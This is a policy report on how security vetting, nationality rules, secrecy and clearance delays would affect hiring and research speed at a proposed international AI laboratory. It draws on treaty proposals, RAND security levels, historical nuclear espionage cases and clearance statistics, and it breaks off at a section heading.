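# Security vetting and secrecy in an international AI laboratory: effects on hiring and research speed

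## What a single international AI laboratory would ask of its staff

A single international AI laboratory is a proposed institution in which a group of governments would develop the most advanced artificial intelligence together and forbid anyone else to develop it. Its supporters hope to end the race between companies and between countries, and to leave only one project to guard. The most capable AI models now come mainly from private companies known as frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their researchers can start work without government approval.

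Researchers at a laboratory with the security of a nuclear weapons site would probably need a security clearance, which is a government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see secret information. Officials weigh the finished investigation and grant or refuse the clearance at a stage called adjudication. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person sees only the information that their own task requires. Compartmentalization goes further and divides an organization's information and staff into groups that may not freely share with one another. A publication ban is a rule that results may not leave the laboratory, or may leave only after a long delay or official approval.

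Rules like these could keep good people out of the laboratory, because some candidates would fail the vetting and others would refuse the conditions. They could also lower its research velocity, which is how quickly a group turns ideas into tested results that others can build on. The size of both effects depends on how much security the governments choose, and the published proposals differ on this or leave it open.

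### One permitted laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the strict version of such a laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most kinds of work.) A treaty would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to train AI models using more than a set amount of computation. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building.

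Hausenloy and colleagues devote only a few sentences to staff requirements. Scientists would work in compartments, pass strict background checks and remain under "lifestyle monitoring" after they were hired. The paper does not define that phrase, but comes closest when it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. By its account, the agency scrutinizes the finances, psychological fitness and personal connections of scientists at nuclear facilities. Every scientist would also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the penalties for breaking it would include prison.

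The proposal also includes a non-compete clause, which would keep scientists from joining similar AI projects after they leave MAGIC. An ordinary non-compete clause rules out only some employers, usually for a limited time. This one has no end date, and the treaty would already have outlawed every other advanced AI project, so a researcher who disliked working at MAGIC would have to leave the field.

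MAGIC would come close to banning publication, but not ban it outright. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that publishing a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models much stronger. They therefore want the laboratory to vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with other researchers, including those in member countries.

Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that centralizing and suppressing safety research could be inefficient and limit innovation, and that a variety of research groups would likely make faster progress on safety. This is a serious drawback for MAGIC, whose mandate is to build AI safely rather than soon. A supporter can accept slow progress towards more powerful systems, but slow progress on making them safe is harder to accept. The paper suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a remedy, each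 with its own scientific direction, and accepts that this would somewhat weaken security and control. It sets the drawbacks against the laboratory's attractions, which are exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and money, but does not estimate how the two would balance.

Other plans also propose a single permitted site. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes preventing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for twenty years, then building the science of controllable AI under a stable international system. Its executive summary sets no vetting, secrecy or publication terms for the scientists who would do that work.

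Slowing AI down does not have to mean secrecy either. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The plan would stretch development over perhaps a decade, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

### Two looser designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, excluding China, instead of a laboratory for the whole world. The main model is the F-35 fighter development program, in which allies share the costs and the American government has first access. The project's computers would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run its physical, computer and personnel security.

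The looser membership therefore doesn't ease the requirements on staff. At many government sites, Belfield notes, an employee must hold citizenship or even have been born in the country, and must not have close friends or family in hostile states. Vetting can cover finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Staff may need advance approval to attend a scientific conference abroad. They may also have to work without their phones or familiar office software in a sealed, windowless room that Belfield compares to a shipping container. Belfield writes that such requirements are likely to "severely impact recruitment and retention, and the speed of R&D".

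Belfield gives no figures for that forecast, which rests on how far these rules are from the present habits of AI companies. Belfield makes it despite ranking the allied partnership first on five of seven criteria, ahead of both a purely private and a purely national project. The paper also points to a reason the harm might be smaller inside a monopoly. Belfield argues that companies are unlikely to adopt the strictest rules voluntarily unless government requires the same of their competitors. If everyone at the frontier works under the same rules, a researcher who dislikes them cannot escape by moving to a rival, though they can still leave AI or never enter it.

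Belfield also weakens one of MAGIC's precedents. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that secrets can be kept. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public from 1942 to 1946, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside it. Perhaps the most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship. Governments that remember Fuchs will be slow to relax vetting for foreign scientists, even those from allied countries.

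*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organization that once ran the world's communications satellites. Nine founding countries would own most of the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The countries would contract the development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than build their own laboratory.

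This design would also leave much more research outside the project. MAGIC's suggested limit for a training run is 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25, twenty times that limit. The limit in Forethought's draft treaty is 10^27, a thousand times MAGIC's, and members could train larger models with the project's approval.

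The plan calls for "very strong" security but sets out no rules for staff. The draft treaty defines a secure project as one whose models nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, and a contractor would have to meet that standard whoever paid the salaries. MacAskill expects the measures to be "arduous". According to Forethought's note, one advantage of an international project is that the best American researchers, who might be reluctant to work for a government project, would be more willing to join and accept its security measures. This hypothesis about motives is in tension with Belfield's forecast. Researchers might well accept hardship for a project they consider legitimate, but nobody has yet been able to test how many would.

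### Why ideas are harder on staff than files

The draft treaty's definition covers stolen models but not stolen ideas, which makes a large difference to the laboratory's staff.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. An organization can store them in a file on a few well-guarded servers that most employees never touch. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, and they sit in code, in documents and in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organization RAND, point out that many of the most valuable insights are short. A person could explain the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a conversation. Engineers across the organization need such insights to do their jobs, so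 access cannot be limited to a few people. Protecting insights therefore means setting rules about where people work, whom they talk to, where they travel and what they publish. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights.

MAGIC would have to guard its ideas as well as its files, because its monopoly would rest on a legal limit on the computation outsiders could use to train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that now needs ten times the legal limit would fit under it in a little over two years, provided that outsiders had the same techniques. Each leaked technique would help them get there sooner. Hausenloy and colleagues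 acknowledge that more efficient training could make their limit unworkable, and they propose to lower it over time.

### What the highest security levels demand

RAND's insight security levels are a five-level scale of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table follows Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The budgets are for one operation, and the staff column gives examples.

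| Level | Attackers it should stop | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Little beyond ordinary login and device security |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research on a need-to-know basis; security training; formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees: ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Background screening; formal compartments; spot checks; no personal devices for research |
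| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Travel approval; reports on personal relationships; review of publications; searches on the way out |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have the measures of levels 1 and 2, and that level 3 resembles the measures at defense contractors. Level 4 would go well beyond this. A security team would combine records of who entered which building with staff members' trips to high-risk places, their unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of their communications. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to disclose every relationship that might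 expose them to pressure. Some would have to take vacations so that a stand-in could notice anything wrong. Papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work would be reviewed. Remote access would be possible only from a few approved, fixed locations. For an international staff, the travel rules may be the hardest part, since a researcher whose parents live in a country on the high-risk list would need permission to visit them.

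At level 5, staff would lose even that remote access and could work on protected insights only inside secure premises, though Hausenloy and colleagues thought it unnecessary to move researchers to a single site because so much AI work can be done remotely. Staff could not discuss those insights anywhere else, even in private conversation, which amounts to a ban on publishing them. Some might have to live on or beside the site, and some could be barred from visiting certain countries or events altogether. In the most sensitive areas, each person would belong to one compartment or a few closely related ones.

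At level 5, the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit access to people within a single national clearance regime, such as cleared "U.S. persons", with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. Taken literally, this rules out a multinational laboratory at that level. They do allow for an "equivalent verification process", so member states might build a joint clearance system and argue that it qualifies. Belfield notes that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. A body that included both the United States and China, as MAGIC's designers hope, would have no such history. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may trade off directly against security. They suggest wide membership of the treaty with narrow participation in the most advanced research, which would exclude scientists from many member countries from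 that work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figure for how much levels 4 and 5 would slow the work. They drew mainly on a workshop in May 2025 and on follow-up interviews, with twenty experts in all. Their list of participants shows four people with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and only one in AI research, so researchers had little say in judging how the measures would affect them. Whether they argued for strong security or stressed its burdens, the experts did not generally dispute that it was needed or that the burdens were heavy. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

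Governments could apply different security levels to different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organization decide which insights are sensitive, and they mention combining level 4 for weights with level 2 for insights. A similar combination could be enough for the Intelsat plan, which focuses on stolen models, and many of its contractors' researchers might then notice little more than need-to-know sharing and security training. MAGIC would need level 4 or 5 for at least its most powerful techniques. Its researchers would use those techniques every day, so few of them could avoid the rules.

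## Nationality rules and the number of researchers who could be cleared

Governments usually check citizenship first when they vet someone, and they give clearances mainly to their own citizens. The planners of an international laboratory would therefore want to know which citizenships the leading AI researchers hold. The popular figures instead count researchers by the country where they took their first degree, because that is easier to find on a CV.

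### Where leading researchers study and work

The newest figures come from The Economist, whose journalists in March 2026 studied a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. They traced where the papers' almost 4,000 authors had studied and where they worked. They used the same method as MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, had used it to study the 2019 and 2022 meetings.

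The table also includes figures for the earlier years from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and one 2022 figure from Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | 51% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
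| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those at American institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, still in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Over the same six years, the share of authors with an American first degree fell from 20% to 12%. At American institutions, authors with Chinese first degrees are now about as common as authors with American ones.

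Chinese researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But more young researchers now never leave China.

Conference authors are an imperfect guide to the staff of frontier laboratories. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many leading Americans work at companies that publish little. It also found that 15% of 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, though that group includes marketing and design staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China.

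### A first degree is not a passport

MacroPolo (2020) described researchers who work outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals". This measure includes an American who took a first degree in Toronto and then returned home to work, but excludes a Chinese citizen who took one in California and stayed. Sheehan, who worked on the study, now calls the first degree only a "rough proxy" for origin.

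AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warned that a secret American project might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted, because nearly half of top researchers come originally from China. That figure is based on where researchers earned their first degrees rather than on citizenship. It also covers researchers worldwide, including many who have never worked outside China and whom an American project would not expect to hire. Among researchers already at American institutions, the figure is about 35%, and some of that group are now American citizens.

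Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers could be cleared under nationality rules. *Voices of Innovation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, offers indirect evidence. It reports that about 74% of foreign-born graduates of the leading American AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. Some of them may not succeed, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. It also makes one of the few claims about actual citizenship, that a "double-digit percentage" of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, but it gives no source, and the phrase could mean 10% or 40%.

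The Economist's numbers imply a rough upper limit on the share of candidates that a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude. If 51% of authors have a Chinese first degree and 68% of those are still in China, then about 16% of all authors have a Chinese first degree and live elsewhere. About 63% of all authors work outside Chinese organizations. A laboratory that recruited only from this 63%, and turned away everyone with a Chinese first degree, would lose about a quarter of its candidates. A citizenship rule would exclude fewer, since researchers who have become American, British or Canadian could still apply. But the estimate doesn't count Russians, Iranians, citizens of any other country that the members distrust, or people who would fail vetting for personal reasons.

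### How allies accept one another's clearances

NATO and the European Union already let people from many countries read the same secrets, and neither investigates its own staff. Each member state has a national security authority, which oversees the vetting of that country's citizens and certifies that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The organization and the other members accept that certificate without repeating the investigation.

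The security rules that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2013 set common minimum standards for vetting. An investigation for the "secret" level covers at least the previous five years of a person's life, and one for the top level covers ten. National authorities must renew a top-level clearance at least every five years. The EU institution decides whether to authorize its employee to see secrets, but it relies on the national authority's assurance. Authorized employees may still see only the secrets they need for their work.

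An international laboratory could copy this system. Each member government would vet its own citizens, and the treaty would oblige the laboratory to accept the results. Nobody would need to build a new investigative service, and no government would have to open its police and intelligence files to foreigners. However, each government would still make its own judgments, so two members could apply the same written standard and disagree about how much past drug use or an old political membership should count.

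Security vetting works best for people who are citizens of only one country and have always lived there, but AI researchers move between countries unusually often. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 53% of top researchers worked outside the country of their first degree.

Someone with two citizenships may have obligations to a state whose records the vetting country cannot see. American adjudication guidelines do not treat a second citizenship as disqualifying in itself, and officials look for divided loyalty or attempts to hide the connection. If both countries belong to the laboratory, they can agree on which of them will investigate, but if only one does, it has to decide without the other country's records. This problem arises less often with Chinese researchers, because Chinese law does not recognize dual nationality, and Chinese citizens who settle abroad and take another citizenship lose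 their Chinese one.

Long residence abroad creates a similar gap even for someone with a single passport. Investigators need to be able to check with employers and landlords and see police records. Under the EU rules, a national authority should ask the country of residence for help. That is reasonable for an Italian who has been working in Paris, but an Italian, even if loyal, is much harder to check after spending the last eight years at a laboratory in Beijing.

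Relatives in a rival state are an obstacle that is harder to overcome, because the researcher can do nothing about them. EU authorities may take the circumstances of a spouse or close relative into account, since even a loyal researcher could be pressured. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher at an American company who visits home in an adversarial country, where officials demand confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. Changing citizenship would not protect that researcher's parents from such pressure.

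Citizens of countries outside the treaty have no member government to vouch for them. The EU rules allow a member state to investigate a foreigner where its own law permits. Under a similar rule, a treaty member could sponsor an Indian researcher who has lived there for years. Without such an arrangement, the laboratory would lose many potential researchers. In 2019, 11% of the authors at American institutions had first degrees from India, the same share as from all of Europe. Governments would also remember Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded Urenco to enrich uranium. Khan took its centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment program.

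Mutual acceptance also exposes every member to the failures of the others. Herman Simm passed documents to Russia while heading the office in Estonia's defense ministry that protected NATO secrets and handled clearances. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in 2009. A government that doubts a partner's vetting rarely openly rejects the partner's certificates. It can share less instead, because no clearance entitles anyone to information that its owner does not want to release.

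### The Montreal Laboratory

Nationality rules affected clearance at an international laboratory during the Second World War. In late 1942, Britain moved a group of nuclear scientists from Cambridge to Montreal, where they worked with Canadian colleagues on a heavy-water reactor to produce plutonium. The first director was Hans von Halban, an Austrian-born physicist who had become a French citizen. Several senior scientists were refugees or exiles from continental Europe, including the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, the Czech physicist George Placzek and the Italian physicist Bruno Pontecorvo.

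The British government had accepted these people, but the Americans worried about a staff with so many nationalities and about Halban's ties to French colleagues in occupied Paris. In January 1943, partly because of these concerns, the United States sharply restricted what it would share with the British and Canadians. American officials also suspected that Britain wanted the research for its industry after the war, and their own project had grown so large that they needed British help less.

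The Montreal scientists had counted on American results, uranium and heavy water. Without them, work on the reactor almost stopped and morale fell. Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to resume cooperation, but approval to build a large reactor came only in the spring of 1944, when the British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban. The Americans supplied some irradiated uranium but still withheld the chemistry of separating plutonium, so Goldschmidt's group had to work out its own process. Canada's first small reactor started up in September 1945, days after the war ended.

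The foreign scientists at Montreal kept their jobs, but the whole laboratory, including its British and Canadian staff, lost access to information because of them. A count of cleared staff would miss this cost. An international AI laboratory could suffer similarly if one member country owned most of the computers or techniques. Such ownership is likely under several current plans, which give the United States a dominant role.

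The restrictions did not protect the laboratory from espionage either. Alan Nunn May, a physicist there who passed information and uranium samples to the Soviet Union, was British by birth. Many people thought Pontecorvo's move to the Soviet Union in 1950 justified the earlier suspicions, but nobody has proved that he spied.

### What Fuchs did to trust between allies

The case of Klaus Fuchs shows why a government might refuse to rely on even its closest partner. Fuchs had been a communist in Germany before fleeing to Britain in 1933. British officials had reports of this when he joined their atomic project in 1941, but they thought the evidence was weak and that he was useful. Britain gave him citizenship in 1942 and sent him to the United States the following year with a group of British scientists.

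General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted British assurances that the members of the British group had been vetted, and American investigators did not vet them again. Klaus Fuchs, one of its members, moved to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in January 1950, and his confession helped end talks on closer nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States.

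Fuchs would have qualified under a NATO-style system, because he had citizenship of a member state and a clearance from its government. When countries accept each other's clearances, one country's mistake affects all of them. A second check by the Americans might have found his communist past, and a modern laboratory could require a second check for its most sensitive posts. But American vetting was not reliably better. Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed it and also gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Of these three spies, only Fuchs was foreign-born, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped the other two.

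### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the American government briefly applied a nationality rule to a working frontier laboratory. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a license to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. American export law had long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it had not treated access to an AI model this way before.

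According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But the order covered every nationality, so it applied to a Canadian engineer as well as a Chinese one. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers to comply. According to Mayer Brown, the company could not block only foreigners at such short notice.

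The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the rule for Fable 5 in place. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Anthropic would give federal authorities new models to test before release. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost the right to use Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for two and a half.

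Little is known about how the rule affected work at Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that many Anthropic employees were foreign nationals. Albergotti thought that if the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, developing frontier models might become illegal in practice, because so many foreigners work on them. The New York Times described the staff of roughly 3,000 as confused and in a "holding pattern", according to the summary in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026).

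None of these accounts gives the number of foreign employees, says whether their American colleagues kept using the models internally, or identifies a project that fell behind. The staff could still use Anthropic's older models. Two weeks is also too short to show whether researchers would resign over a permanent rule, especially when the company was publicly trying to get this one reversed. The episode shows how quickly a rule based on citizenship can affect employees a company already trusts.

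A rule based on US export regulations would exclude a different set of people than a clearance requirement would. The regulations do not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, whereas an American security clearance normally requires citizenship. A Chinese researcher with a green card might therefore keep access under the export rule but lose it under a clearance requirement.

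### Would strict security drive the talent away?

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) had argued a year earlier that no country should try to make its AI companies secure against the strongest states. Closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort. It would also mean removing Chinese nationals from the companies, and many other employees would struggle to get a clearance. Most of those people would continue their AI research abroad, strengthening the country's competitors, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. The three recommend a lower standard, good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction.

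The concern that rejected researchers will help a competitor is weaker for a single international laboratory, because a treaty like MAGIC's would forbid competitors. But the laboratory would still lose the skills of the people it rejected, and those people would be the most useful recruits for any country that stayed outside the treaty or cheated.

The evidence on whether suspicion alone makes people leave is mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of electronic devices and high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed. This is some evidence against a mass departure, but nobody had barred these researchers from their main work, so it cannot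 show what they would have done under the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The effect on people deciding whether to come may be larger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reported that Anthropic listed immigration policy as a risk when it prepared to go public.

Another reply is that the strictest rules need not apply to everyone. Sella Nevo, lead author of an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI companies does not require direct access to the weights of the best models. Only small groups would face the most extreme measures. This reply is convincing for weights but less so for algorithmic insights.

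### Vetting people instead of passports

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes to judge foreign researchers by their own conduct and contacts. Its model is an American arms export rule under which nationality alone does not bar a person from access to military technology. An employer can rely on a clearance from the host government, or it can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.

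Screening would depend on how much damage a person could do. For most employees, the laboratory would check only their legal status and government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help build weapons, would face the fuller review of contacts. The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continued monitoring.

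This would let in many people whom a ban would exclude, such as a Chinese citizen who left at eighteen and has no close family or property there. It also puts some attention on native-born employees, who were a large part of the problem in the 1940s. But the review of contacts could still exclude many people, because almost any emigrant who telephones home has continuing contact with citizens of the country of origin. The reviewers would have to decide which contacts are dangerous, and a cautious reviewer could reject nearly everyone from China without ever mentioning nationality.

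Company security staff are also poorly placed to make that decision. They lack access to government intelligence, and California law entitles job applicants to a copy of some background reports, which discourages investigators from including suspicions about foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers AI companies help with vetting. Hendrycks and colleagues have doubts about the highest level of security, but they also want governments to help companies investigate applicants more thoroughly. An international laboratory could write its own vetting procedure into its treaty but would still depend on member governments for the intelligence.

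Nationality rules would still exclude some researchers. Existing American exceptions let citizens of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. An employer must apply for a license for each of them separately and keep that person away from the controlled work while officials decide. For military technology, American policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security would therefore bar them from some weapons-related tests but not from frontier models in general. That compromise suits a company where most people never handle controlled information, but it would suit MAGIC less well because many more of its researchers would be in the strictest tier.

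### A laboratory of allies or one with China

An allied laboratory, such as the partnership Belfield describes, could start with the clearances that most of its members already accept from one another. It would exclude the 37% of NeurIPS authors who work for Chinese organizations, but it probably could not have hired most of them anyway. It would still have to decide whether to hire Chinese citizens who already live in member countries, and individual vetting could keep much of that group eligible.

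The allied laboratory's larger problem would be the researchers outside it. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers who wrote the main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. China can evidently train and keep enough researchers to do advanced work without foreign laboratories. The allied laboratory would not be the only one doing such work unless China's government agreed to stop while others continued.

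A laboratory that included China could draw on both groups, and Chinese citizenship would no longer be a reason for refusal. But vetting could not work as it does in NATO, whose members can accept one another's clearances because they mostly fear the same outsiders. A Chinese clearance would show that Beijing trusts the researcher, which would not reassure American officials if Beijing is the government they are worried about. Chinese officials would see an American clearance in the same way. Vetting could still find criminals, people with dangerous debts and agents of countries outside the treaty, but it could not stop the members from learning everything through their own employees.

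The governments might accept that and keep secrets only from outsiders. Every member would then be entitled to the results, and having parents in Shanghai would matter much less to a researcher's clearance, since Beijing would not need to pressure anyone for information it already received. But the United States would have to share its best techniques with its main rival. If it refused, the laboratory could separate its staff by nationality and let each group see only part of the work. It would then employ researchers from everywhere, but many of them, like Goldschmidt, would have to work out for themselves what colleagues on the same project already knew.

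## How long clearance takes and how many recruits are lost while waiting

A researcher who meets the nationality rules still has to wait for a clearance decision. Most published waiting times come from the United States, where a Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee takes eight months on average. Some candidates may take other offers rather than wait that long.

### One application, step by step

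Suppose an American researcher leaves a private AI company for a post at the international laboratory that requires a Top Secret clearance. The new employer has to sponsor the application, and the researcher has to fill in a long form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts and drug use. Officials quoted in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that this takes three to ten days, and two to five more if the form contains mistakes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, finds mistakes in 5% of forms. Officials at the US Agency for International Development put their agency's figure at 50%.

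Investigators then check records and interview relatives, friends, employers, colleagues and neighbors. Adjudicators read the completed file and decide whether to grant clearance. If they intend to refuse, they send the applicant a statement of reasons, which the applicant can contest.

Even a successful applicant may not be able to start, because some agencies also require a polygraph test, which records signs such as pulse and sweating during questioning. Some intelligence programs require separate approval to see "sensitive compartmented information", which the government keeps under formal access controls. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) estimates in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that a Top Secret clearance with this extra access takes at least six months, and often a year or more.

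The extra approval can be expensive by itself. According to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on the security of government contractors, a pilot program in the US Department of the Air Force cut the processing time for compartmented access by 60–80%, which recovered about $100 million a year in billable contractor work. Contractors at the same meeting complained that the military departments had made no progress on the wider problem for more than a year.

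### Why the official averages disagree

The eight-month figure comes from numbers that DCSA presented in September 2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. The average Top Secret case for a contractor took 243 days, with 20 spent preparing the application for the investigators, 97 on the investigation and 126 on adjudication. A Secret clearance, one level lower, took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication. At both levels, adjudication now takes longer than investigation.

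Other official figures are lower, mainly because they exclude slow cases or parts of the process. Until recently, American agencies reported the average for only the fastest 90% of cases. Some figures cover only the investigation, and government-wide averages mix contractors with soldiers and civil servants. The table includes numbers from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* and *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, both from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of American vetting reform.

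| What the average covers | Top Secret | Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors, all cases, reported September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Defense contractors, fastest 90%, late 2025 | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, late 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90%, mid-2026 | 60 days | 40 days | Performance Accountability Council |

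The newer figure of 243 days includes the slowest cases, so the rise from 227 days doesn't show that the service became slower. A manager who mistook the 60-day figure for the whole wait would expect a new employee six months too early.

Some older figures are also wrong. DCSA was supposed to calculate the average for the fastest 90% by removing the slowest tenth of cases once and measuring every stage on the rest. GAO found that it also removed the slowest tenth at each stage separately, which made every stage look faster. For one agency, the first stage took 36 days rather than the reported 28. DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it in fiscal year 2025. Of the 42 waiting-time statistics GAO checked, 36 were inaccurate, most of them for this reason.

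The closest comparison for a guarded AI laboratory is probably the Energy Department, whose contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Its charts in the NISPPAC minutes label two monthly averages for new Top Secret clearances in 2025, 153 days and 187 days. Both cover only the fastest 90% of cases. They are somewhat shorter than the defense contractors' 227 days but still amount to five or six months.

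Britain's vetting service has had a target of 95 days for Developed Vetting, its clearance for regular access to top-secret material. The country's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the service had been missing its targets. The European Union has no common waiting time, because each member state vets its own citizens. An international laboratory would have the same problem, and colleagues hired on the same day could start months apart depending on their nationality.

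### Few refusals, and no count of withdrawals

American officials rarely refuse a clearance. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the office that reviews contractors' cases before a refusal, told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. In the previous year, the office had reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

The laboratory could lose more than 2% of its candidates. The 98% includes reinvestigations of people who had already passed once, and new applicants may do worse. It also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. LawAI warns that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage AI specialists, especially around Silicon Valley. Most current applicants are also not AI researchers, and AI researchers' years abroad would give adjudicators more foreign contacts to consider.

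Information about people who give up while they wait is even scarcer. The Performance Accountability Council's mid-2026 metrics cover twelve indicators, including waiting times, unfinished investigations and security alerts, but not the number of candidates who withdrew. Contractors have asked DCSA for a simpler figure, the number of applications it sends back as incomplete or faulty. ClearanceJobs reported that the agency probably has the data but would first need to define what to count.

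### What a 243-day wait would do to recruitment

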